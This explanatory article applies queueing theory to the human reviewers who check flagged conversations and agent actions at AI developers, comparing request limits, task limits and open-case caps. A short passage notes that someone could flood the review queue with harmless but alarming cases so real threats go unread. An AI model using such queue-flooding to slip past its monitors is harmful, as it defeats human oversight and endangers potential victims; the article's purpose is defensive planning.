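# Per-user limits and admission control for human safety review at AI developers

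## Human safety review at AI developers and the case for limiting demand on it

Companies that offer large AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), monitor how people use them. Automated systems scan the traffic and flag anything that may break the company's rules, such as a request for help with an attack or a series of messages that looks like fraud. Similar systems monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and using other software. People then examine some of the *flagged cases*, which are the requests, conversations, accounts and agent actions that an automated system has marked for possible human review.

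A company can expand the automated part of safety review by buying more computers, but the human part grows only as fast as the company can hire and train reviewers. *Review capacity*, the number of flagged cases that a developer's human reviewers can examine carefully in a given time, is therefore more or less fixed in the short run. All users draw on it, mostly without knowing, and some could use far more of it than others. One account that runs hundreds of agents at once, or one person who tries a forbidden request in hundreds of wordings, might produce more flagged cases in an afternoon than a thousand ordinary users do in a month. Network engineers have long dealt with customers who crowd out the rest, often by capping what each customer may send or have in progress. Developers already publish usage limits of this sort to manage computing load. Setting them with reviewers' time in mind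 is a different proposal and is harder to judge.

### From a flag to an appeal

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He had noted her hobbies and the places she went, and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility. OpenAI detected the danger, reviewed the conversation and reported it to the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida. He was arrested and released on bail, then later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report on a Korean news site. Reviewers have to judge from text alone whether a user's statements are true. This man had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

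OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the steps that such a conversation goes through. To detect it, OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Together, these tools check behaviour over time as well as single messages, because some risks appear only across a long conversation or several conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists user reports and third-party notices as ways a case can begin.

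A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI's stated reason is that automated systems may pick up a signal of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. People write about violence in fiction, in history essays and in anger, and their words can be similar to those of someone planning violence. The reviewer can dismiss the case, lower its priority, find a violation, or escalate the case for more detailed review.

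Escalation matters for capacity because one conversation can take up human time twice. When there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The criteria for notification are deliberately flexible because a user may never explicitly state the target, means and timing. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made a little over two referrals a day in that quarter. OpenAI gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases were reviewed for each referral.

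Most cases go no further than the company and the user. When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately, bans their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Milder measures include warnings and restrictions on sharing content. Whether to refer a user to the police is a separate, harder decision, and a company can get it wrong even after correctly banning the user. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community of Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town that had suffered a mass shooting, for not alerting the police to an account that the company had banned in June 2025. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI's description of its process because it left out that case.

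The user can then appeal, by email or through customer support, and add information that the reviewer did not have. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the decision. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) gives a target of ten business days for reports, appeals and complaints, or longer for complex matters.

### Whose time a case takes

Misuse reviews and appeals may involve the same conversation, but they make different demands. Nobody in a misuse case has asked for the review, and the suspected user may be trying to avoid it. Someone who appeals wants a human to review the case and may have useful facts to offer. Appeals also rise with bans, whether or not the bans are right. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, up from 52,000 in Anthropic's figures for the previous six months.

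A person may not read every appeal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs describes losing an account after pasting in the résumés of candidates whose job is to attack systems with permission. OpenAI refused the appeal in a form letter that ruled out further appeals, and the recruiter concluded that no human had seen it. This is one person's unverified report, and a human reviewer can send a form letter too. But the deactivation is a plausible *false positive*, a flag or restriction on activity that breaks no rule, and a reviewer could correct that kind of mistake in a few minutes.

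Developers also check what their own agents do. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts that went to its safety and security staff, according to IT Brief UK. That is fewer than one in ten thousand, and many of those alerts came from employees deliberately testing the monitor. The human workload looks small compared with the appeals, but each case could take a long time, since a reviewer may have to reconstruct many technical steps to learn whether an agent did something dangerous or just odd.

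Safety review by the developer is separate from the approvals that customers give to their own agents. Many coding agents stop before a risky step, such as deleting files, and ask the person who started them for permission. That person may face dozens of these requests a day and begin to approve them without reading, which is a safety problem. But these approvals take up the customer's time and add no work for the developer's reviewers unless the developer's monitoring separately flags the same action. A customer who runs a hundred agents and gives a hundred approvals an hour may therefore put less load on safety review than a customer with a single agent and a suspicious task.

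### Why reviewers are scarce

OpenAI's wording suggests that it has few human reviewers. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI said that "a small team" reviewed conversations from users who intended to harm others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) uses the same phrase about a feature that lets an adult name someone for the company to notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. Pulitzer Center's undated article *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that "cannot keep up". OpenAI's account of its process contains no staffing figures that would show how many reviewers it has.

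A company with OpenAI's resources could presumably hire more people, so the scarcity is partly a choice. But reviewers need training in the company's policies before their judgements are useful, and they work with material that can be violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing. They also read private conversations. OpenAI limits their access to user information, confines the work to secure systems and binds them to confidentiality, so it cannot simply give the extra cases from a busy week to whoever is free. Each additional reader also reduces users' privacy. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT prompts to improve the models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. That work is different from safety review, but the discomfort at strangers reading one's chats applies to both.

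Urgent work makes the shortage worse. Trained people review every Trusted Contact notification before it goes out, and OpenAI tries to finish each review in under an hour. A team can meet a target like that only if a reviewer is usually free when a case arrives, so the company has to pay reviewers for hours when they have little to do. The most serious cases also need specialists, such as psychiatrists or threat investigators, and ordinary reviewers cannot replace them when several such cases arrive together.

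The volume of traffic is another reason to limit demand on reviewers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning each week (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). As an illustration, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each person and read for thirty hours a week would finish 180 cases, so this category alone would need more than 6,600 reviewers. The real load must be far smaller, because ChatGPT answers most such conversations itself by pointing to helplines, and a person sees only some of them. But even a small increase in the share the software passes on could overwhelm a small team.

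The company's decisions about what to look for also change the review load. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Adding that category created more work, even though such conversations were already taking place. For child exploitation alone, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Hash-matching can find known images without a human reader, so the count does not translate directly into reviewers' hours.

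There is some outside evidence that human safety review is strained, but it is weak. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, submitted 20 reports of harmful content through ChatGPT's form for EU users, and got no response to 19. But reviewers could have read those reports without replying, since OpenAI says in its guidance for British users that it follows up only if it needs more information or has more to share.

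### A clinic with three doctors

The terms used here come from queueing theory, and a small clinic can illustrate them. Suppose it has three doctors who spend an average of fifteen minutes (the *service time*) with each patient, so together they can see twelve patients an hour. The *arrival rate* is the number of patients who come in per hour, and those who have to wait form the *queue*. *Utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the doctors can see patients, so if nine patients arrive per hour, it is 9/12, or 75%. Some patients will still wait at 75%, because they arrive in bunches and some take much longer than fifteen minutes. If fifteen arrive per hour, utilisation is 125% and the queue grows by three every hour, which leaves 24 patients waiting after an eight-hour day.

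Now suppose a local employer sends forty of its staff for check-ups on the same morning. They will occupy all three doctors for three hours and twenty minutes, and if the clinic sees people in order of arrival, a man with chest pains who arrives just after them will wait that long. *Admission control* is any rule, applied at the front desk, that decides whether an arrival may come in. One kind is a *rate limit*, which caps how much someone may start in a given time, such as four new patients an hour from any one employer. Another is a *concurrency cap*, which limits how much someone may have in progress at once, such as three of the employer's staff in the building, whether waiting or with a doctor.

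The two rules work differently when the clinic is short of doctors. If two of the doctors fall ill, the clinic can see only four patients an hour. The rate limit still admits four an hour from the one employer, enough to take up all of the remaining doctor's time. The concurrency cap admits the next employee only when an earlier one leaves, so admissions slow to the doctor's pace. But under the cap, three long consultations can shut out the rest of the employer's staff, including anyone with an urgent problem.

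Neither rule adds doctors, but both help when a few sources account for much of the demand. If fifteen unrelated people arrive every hour, a limit per employer does nothing, and the clinic needs more doctors or fewer patients. The same holds for an AI developer, where reviewers correspond to doctors, flagged cases to patients, and users to employers. An *open-case cap* limits how many of a user's flagged cases can await a decision at once, and corresponds to the limit on staff in the building.

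The comparison with a clinic fails at admission in two ways. An employer decides how many staff to send, whereas software generates flagged cases from a user's activity, sometimes wrongly, so the recruiter with the résumés would use up an allowance of flagged cases without breaking any rules. A patient also knows when the receptionist turns them away and can go to another clinic, neither of which is true of a flagged case.

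### A lost packet and an unread case

Networks can usually drop excess traffic with little harm. A router whose memory is full discards some packets, the small units in which data travels. Under TCP, one of the internet's main transport protocols, a sender that receives no acknowledgement resends the packet and slows down, which helps relieve the overload. The loss usually delays the data by only a fraction of a second. Where lost packets aren't resent, as in many live voice calls, the result is a brief gap in the sound.

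Unlike a network packet, an unread case has no sender who wants it delivered. Had OpenAI discarded the Florida conversation because the queue was full, the man would not have resubmitted it, and his former girlfriend would not have known there was anything to submit. The company might have learned of the loss only from the news. Someone with bad intentions could try to cause such a loss by filling the queue with harmless cases that look alarming. Appeals are more like packets, because a user who hears nothing can write again, at least until the company refuses further requests.

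A limit that discards flagged cases above some number per user would shorten the queue, but it would defeat the queue's purpose by leaving those cases unreviewed. A safer design makes a user with several undecided cases wait before starting more requests or agents, while the existing cases stay in line for a reviewer. Whether this can protect review capacity depends on how concentrated the demand is and how easily a determined user can spread it over several accounts. Discarding cases puts potential victims at risk, whereas holding back activity delays the users whom the software flags, including *legitimate users*, whose activity breaks no rule.

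## Measuring how much work reviewers can take

Before a developer can limit each user to a share of review capacity, it has to know how large that capacity is and how much of it is already in use. Call centres have long worked this out from a few measurements and a formula for waiting times. The same method can be used for safety review, but flagged cases often don't meet the formula's assumptions, and each unmet assumption means the team needs more spare capacity.

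### Review time and reviewers' hours

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan the work of its thousands of content moderators. Facebook times each case from when it appears on the reviewer's screen until the decision, then subtracts inactive time, which it estimates from pauses in mouse and keyboard use. That may suit short posts, but someone reading a long conversation closely might not touch the mouse for several minutes, so an AI developer would have to allow longer pauses before counting a reviewer as inactive.

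An AI developer also has to measure reviewers' hours carefully. Facebook records when reviewers log in and out, and finds that productive hours often fall short of total working hours. A team of ten may have only seven or eight people reviewing at any moment. The developer also has to time each type of case separately, because an account suspected of fraud and an agent's activity log can take very different amounts of work, and an average over all cases will shift whenever the mix does.

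Reviews done in a rush give misleading times. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who check AI-generated work while more of it piles up. Each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who weighs delay against error will check fewer items, and less thoroughly, as the queue grows. In one numerical example, when risky items become more common, the reviewer raises the threshold for checking an item from an 11% chance of error to 33%. This is theory, but if safety reviewers behave similarly, times recorded in a busy month will be too short and the company will overestimate its review capacity.

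It is therefore better to measure how long reviews take during a quiet period and to test their quality. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the reviewers' work and measuring how many they catch. It also recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the load exceeded that maximum, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers.

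The calculation should also include cases that come back. Suppose a first review takes 12 minutes, and one decision in ten is appealed and takes another 24. The average case then takes 14.4 minutes of reviewers' time, so ten reviewers can finish about 42 cases an hour, instead of the 50 they could finish without appeals.

### How many cases arrive

The arrival rate is the number of users, times the requests or agent actions per user per hour, times the flag rate. Suppose 200,000 users each send one request an hour on average, and automated systems flag one request in 5,000. If every flagged case goes to a person, reviewers receive 40 an hour, though the rules for choosing cases would normally reduce this. A slightly more sensitive classifier that flags one request in 4,000 raises the number to 50, even if users behave the same way.

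One customer whose agents take 500 actions an hour, with a flag rate of 2%, would add ten cases an hour, as many as 50,000 of the ordinary users. Multiplying average activity by the average flag rate would miss much of this load, because the most active users may also have the highest flag rates. The company should multiply separately for each group of users and add up the results.

A measure of reviewers' workload should count cases rather than flags. At Facebook, two people who report the same post create two review jobs, and a report about one page can create several. If a developer's reviewers handle twenty flags in a conversation by reading it once, counting them as twenty cases would greatly exaggerate the load.

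### Waiting times for a team of ten

*Little's law* connects the arrival rate to the backlog:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $L$ is the average number of cases in the system, whether waiting or under review, $\lambda$ is the number arriving per hour, and $W$ is the average number of hours a case spends in the system. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. If $A$ is the total time that all cases spend in the system during some period, then $A$ divided by the length of the period is $L$, and $A$ divided by the number of cases is $W$. The number of cases divided by the length of the period is $\lambda$, so $L = \lambda W$.

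Little's law holds exactly for any finite period, provided that cases already open at the start count as arrivals. Arrivals need not be steady, and reviewers can take cases in any order. The law also holds for a single type of case or a single user's cases. If a company has 15 open cases on average and 45 arrive per hour, the average case takes 15/45 of an hour, or 20 minutes, from arrival to decision. If the company's logs show 12 minutes, they are probably missing something, such as cases that moved between queues.

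Little's law describes what has already happened. To predict the wait at a different level of traffic, planners often use the *Erlang C formula*, which gives the probability that an arriving case finds every reviewer busy. D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*, mentions its use in sizing large call centres. With $c$ reviewers who can each finish $\mu$ cases an hour, the probability of having to wait is

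$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

where $a = \lambda/\mu$ is the average number of reviewers that the arriving work keeps busy, $\rho = \lambda/(c\mu)$ is the utilisation, and $c!$ means $c \times (c-1) \times \dots \times 1$. The sum in the denominator covers the situations in which $k$ reviewers are busy and at least one is free. The remaining term, which is also the numerator, covers those in which all $c$ are busy. The mean wait in hours before a review begins is then

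$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

Take ten reviewers who need 12 minutes per case on average. Each finishes five an hour, so the team can finish 50.

| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Waiting over 30 minutes | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 41% | 2.5 minutes | 0.3% | 10 cases |
| 45 | 90% | 67% | 8 minutes | 5% | 15 cases |
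| 49 | 98% | 93% | 56 minutes | 56% | 55 cases |
| 50 or more | 100% or more | – | grows without bound | – | grows without bound |

The mean wait rises so steeply because the denominator, $c\mu - \lambda$, is the team's spare capacity, which falls from ten cases an hour to five and then to one. The probability that a case has to wait rises much less, to a little over twice its initial value. Nine extra cases an hour, fewer than the customer with the busy agents produces, increase the mean wait from 2.5 minutes to 56. With a 12-minute review, the average case would take 68 minutes and miss a one-hour target like the one OpenAI has for Trusted Contact notifications.

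These figures are long-run averages. At 49 cases an hour, the queue would take days of steady traffic to reach its average length, so a company that looked only at the first afternoon could think its reviewers were keeping up.

### Why the team needs more slack

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times are exponentially distributed (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that any reviewer can take any case. Safety review will often violate all of these assumptions.

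Cases for review arrive in bursts. When someone posts a new way around a model's safeguards, for example, many people may try it within hours. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) notes that real arrivals change over the day, vary more than the standard model allows and can depend on earlier arrivals. Measuring the backlog in hours of review time helps track a burst, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) does this in a proposal for institutions that review AI output. The backlog at the end of a period is the backlog at the start plus newly admitted work, minus the work reviewers can do in that period, with a minimum of zero.

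Suppose the ten reviewers work around the clock and normally receive 40 cases an hour, but a new method doubles that to 80 for three hours. The team supplies ten hours of review time every hour and now needs sixteen, so after three hours it has a backlog of eighteen hours of work, or 90 cases. A case that arrives then waits almost two hours. Once traffic returns to normal, the team has two hours of spare review time in each hour and needs nine hours to catch up. If it normally received 45 cases an hour, the same backlog would take eighteen hours to clear. Over the day of the burst, traffic averages 45 cases an hour, for which Erlang C gives a mean wait of 8 minutes, but the burst raises the actual mean wait to about half an hour.

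Shift changes have a similar effect because they reduce review capacity. If the whole team stops for a 30-minute handover while 40 cases an hour arrive, 20 cases build up and take two hours to clear. At 45 an hour, the backlog takes four and a half hours to clear. The absence of just one of the ten reviewers triples the mean wait at 40 cases an hour, to about 8 minutes. With two away, arrivals equal capacity and the queue has no stable length. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) shows how planners can adapt the standard formulas to demand that varies predictably over the day. The adapted formulas help with shifts and lunch breaks, but not with surges that planners can't predict, such as those caused by a new misuse method.

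Cases wait longer when review times vary more, even if the mean review time stays the same, because a long case holds up those behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result for a single reviewer, in which the wait is proportional to $(1 + c_s^2)/2$, where $c_s^2$ is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. This factor is 0.5 if every case takes the same time and 1 for the spread that Erlang C assumes. If nine cases in ten take 6 minutes and the tenth takes 66, the mean is still 12 minutes, but the factor is about 1.6. Applying this factor to the team of ten, which is only an approximation, raises the mean wait at 45 cases an hour from 8 minutes to 13. The company would have to admit about 43 cases an hour to bring the wait back to 8 minutes. It should therefore record the spread of review times as well as the mean.

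Cases that only specialists can handle lengthen waits the most, because they divide the team. For simplicity, *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the people who take over an AI system's difficult cases as one pool of interchangeable experts. Suppose instead that two of the ten reviewers must handle all credible threats of violence, which make up eight of the 40 cases an hour. Each group is 80% busy, like the undivided team, but the mean wait for a threat is 21 minutes instead of 2.5. If threats rise to ten of the 40 cases, their queue grows without bound even though the team is still 80% busy on average. To keep the mean wait for threats at 2.5 minutes, the two specialists could take only about four cases an hour and would be idle more than half the time.

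The *square-root safety staffing* rule explains why small groups do so badly. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008) describes the rule for a bank's call centre, where the number of staff needed is roughly $R + \theta\sqrt{R}$. $R$ is the minimum number that could keep up with the work (the same quantity as $a$ above), and $\theta$ rises with the quality of service required. The team of ten has $R = 8$ at 40 cases an hour, so its margin is two people, or a quarter of the minimum. With ten times the traffic and the same $\theta$, the minimum would be 80 people and the margin six or seven, so the team could be busy about 92% of the time.

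A small safety team therefore can't keep its reviewers as busy as a large platform can. In one of Facebook's simulations, reviewers who were busy 96.4% of the time still decided cases in an average of 189 seconds. Reassigning one more queue to them raised utilisation to 99.6% and the average decision time to 1,343 seconds (about 22 minutes). So even a large team has a point beyond which a few extra hours of work cause long delays.

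In practice several of these problems occur together, and no simple formula covers the combination. Makhijani and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on formulas for precise estimates at Facebook, where arrival rates change and there are not always enough reviewers. They instead replay historical cases through the simulator, using the reviewers' real schedules and skills. Koole and Mandelbaum (2002), in *Queueing Models of Call Centers*, call the standard models useful but warn that modern call centres push the theory to its limits. A developer could use Erlang C for a first estimate and then replay its own logs, including those from its worst day.

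### When an agent has to wait for an answer

A 20-minute wait may be harmless in one case and make the review useless in another. In *SARC* (short for state, action space, reward and constraints), a working paper from May 2026, Besanson (2026) builds this difference into a design for controlling AI agents. Some constraints block an action outright, while escalation constraints suspend it and send it to a human operator. The operators work for the company that uses the agent, not for the model's developer, but the same arithmetic applies to their queue.

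Besanson models that queue with Erlang C and compares the mean wait with the action's *reversibility window*, the time within which someone can undo the action without growing costs. If the wait is longer than the window, human oversight comes too late to matter. The company can then add operators, escalate earlier, block that kind of action altogether or deny it by default. SARC requires denial when no operator can deal with a case within the window. Besanson argues that allowing actions by default would remove the human check whenever the queue was long, which is when the company most needs it.

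The paper's main example is an agent that places purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more waits for a procurement manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, change or refuse it. Two managers work weekdays from nine to six and take six minutes per case on average. Outside those hours the order goes to someone on call, and if that person is unavailable, the system denies it. The agent has not yet placed the order, so there is nothing to reverse, and the 600 seconds are a deadline the company chose.

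Comparing the mean wait with the window makes the system look safer than it is. With two such managers, the mean wait reaches ten minutes at about 79% utilisation, and roughly a third of cases then wait longer. The comparison also leaves out the time the review takes. Under Besanson's assumption about review times, nearly one review in five would overrun the ten-minute window even if a manager started at once. A company that adopted the rule should estimate the share of decisions that arrive in time, counting both waiting and review time.

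Besanson also simulated the processing of 1,000 purchase orders 50 times. About 160 orders per run went to a human, which at six minutes each is 16 hours of work. The two simulated operators were busy only 42% of the time, so the simulation gives no evidence about what the denial rule does in an overloaded system.

The paper's sample configuration would be harder to staff. It sends orders from first-time suppliers to a separate operator, who needs 30 minutes for each and so can handle two an hour. In the simulation, roughly seven such orders arrived each hour, making up most of the escalations. They have a longer approval window of four hours, but a single operator would soon fall further behind than that, and the system would deny most of them. Besanson suggests telling the agent about the constraints in advance so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. Halving escalations this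 way could help a saturated queue more than hiring would.

Denial by default works only for actions that the system can hold back. When a developer finds a murder threat in a conversation, there is no action to deny, and someone still has to read the case, even if the review is late.

Where the rule does apply, it may hurt users who did not cause the overload. Suppose the team of ten reviews agents' actions with a 30-minute window. At 40 cases an hour, almost every case reaches a reviewer in time. If one customer's agents raise the total to 49 an hour, the Erlang C formula predicts that more than half of all cases would wait longer than 30 minutes. The real share would be lower because denied cases leave the queue, which shortens the wait for the rest, but many of the denials would still fall on customers whose traffic had not changed.

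## Choosing what to limit for each user

In the example of the overloaded team, one customer's agents raised the load from 40 cases an hour to 49, and other customers shared the delay. To prevent this, a developer could limit the requests a user sends to a model, the agent tasks the user has running, or the user's open cases, which are flagged cases that still await a decision. Developers already limit requests and tasks, which are easy to count and to explain to customers, but neither is a good guide to how much review work a user will create. The number of open cases is a far better guide. However, it is difficult to decide what to do when a user reaches that limit, because the wrong choice can hide a dangerous case from reviewers.

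### How a request limit works

A common way to limit requests is the *token bucket*. The system keeps a running count for each user, which engineers picture as a bucket of tokens. (These have nothing to do with the tokens, or fragments of words, in which developers measure text.)

1. The bucket starts full, with $b$ tokens.
2. It gains $r$ tokens a minute, but never holds more than $b$.
3. Each request that arrives takes one token and goes through.
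4. If a request finds less than one token, the system delays it, refuses it, or lets it through with a mark that gives it lower priority.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives the example of a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. Each packet uses one token. If a packet arrives every millisecond, the first five pass, but the sixth exceeds the limit because only two-thirds of a token is left. A sender who waited three milliseconds between packets would never exceed the limit.

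In any period of $t$ minutes, the number of requests $N$ that a user can get through is at most

$$N \le b + rt$$

because the bucket holds no more than $b$ tokens at the start of the period, gains no more than $rt$ during it, and loses one with each request. With a bucket of 100 tokens that gains 60 a minute, a user could send at most 700 requests in ten minutes. A larger $b$ allows bigger bursts, while $r$ sets the long-run average. A developer can also give each user two buckets, a small one for bursts and a large one for the average over a longer period, and let a request through only if both have a token.

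According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company uses token buckets to limit use of its API, the interface between customers' software and its models. It may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a customer who sent all 60 at once would get errors.

### Published limits and the reasons for them

Anthropic sets its API limits for each organisation. The lowest of its three standard tiers allows 4,000 requests a minute to each of the newest models, and the highest allows 13,000. Anthropic separately limits the amount of text going in and out, and caps monthly spending on the standard tiers at between $500 and $200,000. New organisations may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which rise automatically as the organisation builds up a history. Anthropic says these starting limits help prevent fraud and abuse.

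Anthropic also has *ramp limits*, which restrict how fast a customer's usage can grow. Each minute, a customer can go a fixed step above its highest recent usage, so one whose traffic suddenly jumps may get errors while still well below its ordinary limit. In *Rate limits*, OpenAI similarly advises customers sending at least a million tokens of text a minute to increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. OpenAI's ordinary limits for its Astra, Sol and Terra models run from 5,000 to 15,000 requests a minute across the paid tiers.

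Google also limits tasks. Its coding agent, Jules, works on tasks in the background. The July 2026 version of Google's *Limits and Plans* allows 3, 15 or 60 tasks at once and 15, 100 or 300 in any 24 hours, depending on the subscription. *A faster, smoother and more reliable Jules* (2025) announced the May 2025 limits of five tasks at once and 60 a day, along with work on expanding capacity. As of May 2026, Google allowed its top subscribers three simultaneous tasks and 200 requests a day with the agent in its Gemini app.

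OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits: to prevent misuse, to give customers fair access, and to manage the load on its servers. Its example of misuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, which burdens servers more than reviewers. Anthropic also mentions misuse, capacity and fair distribution, and adds that limits protect customers from spending more than they meant to. None of these documents mentions the number of reviewers, and no developer appears to have published a limit based on it. A company might set such a limit without publishing it, since anyone who knew the threshold could stay just below it.

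The closest example is OpenAI's advice to businesses that build products on its models. OpenAI suggests that they cap each end user's usage and consider either a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who goes over. The second option creates review work, because each user who reaches the limit goes to a human reviewer. Those reviewers also work for the business, not for OpenAI.

### Why request limits protect reviewers poorly

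An organisation that sends 4,000 requests a minute sends 240,000 an hour. If automated systems flag one in 1,000, the organisation produces 240 flags an hour, 4.8 times the 50 cases that the example team of ten can finish.

Few customers would reach 4,000 requests a minute. Anthropic's lowest limit on text sent to Claude Opus 5.5, one of its newest models, is two million tokens a minute, so those requests could average only 500 tokens each, not counting text that the system has recently stored for reuse. If reviewers handled twenty flags as one case, 240 flags an hour would make 12 cases. But a team that already receives 40 cases an hour would then receive 52, more than it can finish.

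A monthly spending cap limits a customer's total requests but can still let flags arrive faster than the team can review them. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per request, a customer with a $500 cap could send 500,000 requests and produce 500 flags in a little over two hours. If each flag needed its own review, the whole team would need ten hours to review them.

Lowering the request limit doesn't solve the problem, because flag rates differ so much between users. To hold this customer to four flags an hour, the developer would have to cut its limit to 4,000 requests an hour, a sixtieth of what it had. Another customer with a flag rate of one in 100,000 would get the same cut, although it would have produced only 2.4 flags an hour at full speed. Someone who tries forbidden prompts and has half of them flagged could still produce 2,000 flags an hour. Holding that person to four would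 take a limit of eight requests an hour, which would make the service useless to almost everyone else.

Ramp limits help reviewers somewhat more, even though the companies explain them in terms of computing load. A customer that followed OpenAI's advice would need about 50 minutes to quadruple its traffic, which gives a safety team time to notice the change. But ramp limits don't help when a user switches from harmless prompts to suspicious ones without sending more requests, or when thousands of people try the same new trick with a few messages each.

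Request limits affect the review queue too indirectly to control it, but they still slow down anyone who automates a search for weaknesses. Low starting limits also keep a new account from producing hundreds of flags before the developer knows anything about its owner.

### Why task limits are also loose

A cap on agent tasks is a concurrency cap. A user has $K$ slots, and each task occupies one from its start until it ends. If a task takes $W$ hours on average, then over a long period the user can complete at most

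$$\frac{K}{W}$$

tasks an hour. This follows from Little's law, because the average number of tasks in progress can't exceed $K$. With three slots and 20-minute tasks, a user can complete nine an hour. A Jules subscriber with 60 slots could complete 180 such tasks an hour, but would reach the daily limit of 300 in well under two hours.

The cap limits the number of tasks but not the number of agents or actions in each one. An agent may read hundreds of files, run commands and search the web before it finishes. Suppose each agent takes 500 actions an hour and monitoring flags one action in 1,000. Three tasks with one agent each then produce 1.5 flags an hour. With 16 agents working at once on each task, the same three tasks produce 24 flags an hour, about half of what the team can review.

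Running 16 agents at once is realistic. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the model writes a script that splits a job among many *sub-agents*. By default, up to 16 run at once, and the user can raise this limit to 256. Three tasks with 256 sub-agents each would produce 384 flags an hour at the same assumed rates. A single run can start up to 1,000 agents in total. Anthropic set these limits to restrict the load on the user's own machine and to prevent runaway loops.

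Other limits on sub-agents also leave gaps. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a session can have at most 25 subordinate threads at a time, but threads in these scripted workflows don't count, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. OpenAI lets a model start sub-agents within a single request. By default, three can be active at once, but customers can raise that number with no fixed maximum, and OpenAI doesn't limit how many the model can create during a run. A developer that wanted to limit agents for the sake of its reviewers would have to count every sub-agent, including those that other sub-agents start.

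Even a complete count of running tasks would not limit the number of cases awaiting review, because a slot becomes free when a task ends, whether or not anyone has reviewed what happened in it. If each of the nine tasks an hour produced one flagged case, and reviewers had not yet reached any of these cases, the user would have 72 undecided cases after eight hours without ever having had more than three tasks running.

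### Capping open cases

An open-case cap fixes that weakness because only a reviewer's decision frees a slot. Suppose the cap is two and a case takes half an hour from the flag to the decision, including the wait. The formula is the same as for tasks, so one user can take up at most 2/0.5, or four, reviews an hour. That is 8% of what the team of ten can do. If the queue lengthens and a decision takes two hours, the same user can take up only one review an hour. The other two limits don't adjust in this way, as the examples so far show:

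| Limit on one user | Assumptions | Most reviews an hour, if decisions take half an hour | Most reviews an hour, if decisions take two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 requests a minute | One request in 1,000 needs a review | 240 | 240 |
| Three tasks at once | 16 agents per task, 500 actions an hour each, one in 1,000 needs a review | 24 | 24 |
| Two open cases | The user always fills the cap | 4 | 1 |

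A rate limit of four flagged cases an hour would match the open-case cap in normal conditions, but someone would have to lower it whenever reviewers were ill, as with the clinic's hourly limit. The open-case cap doesn't require anyone to predict how quickly reviewers will work.

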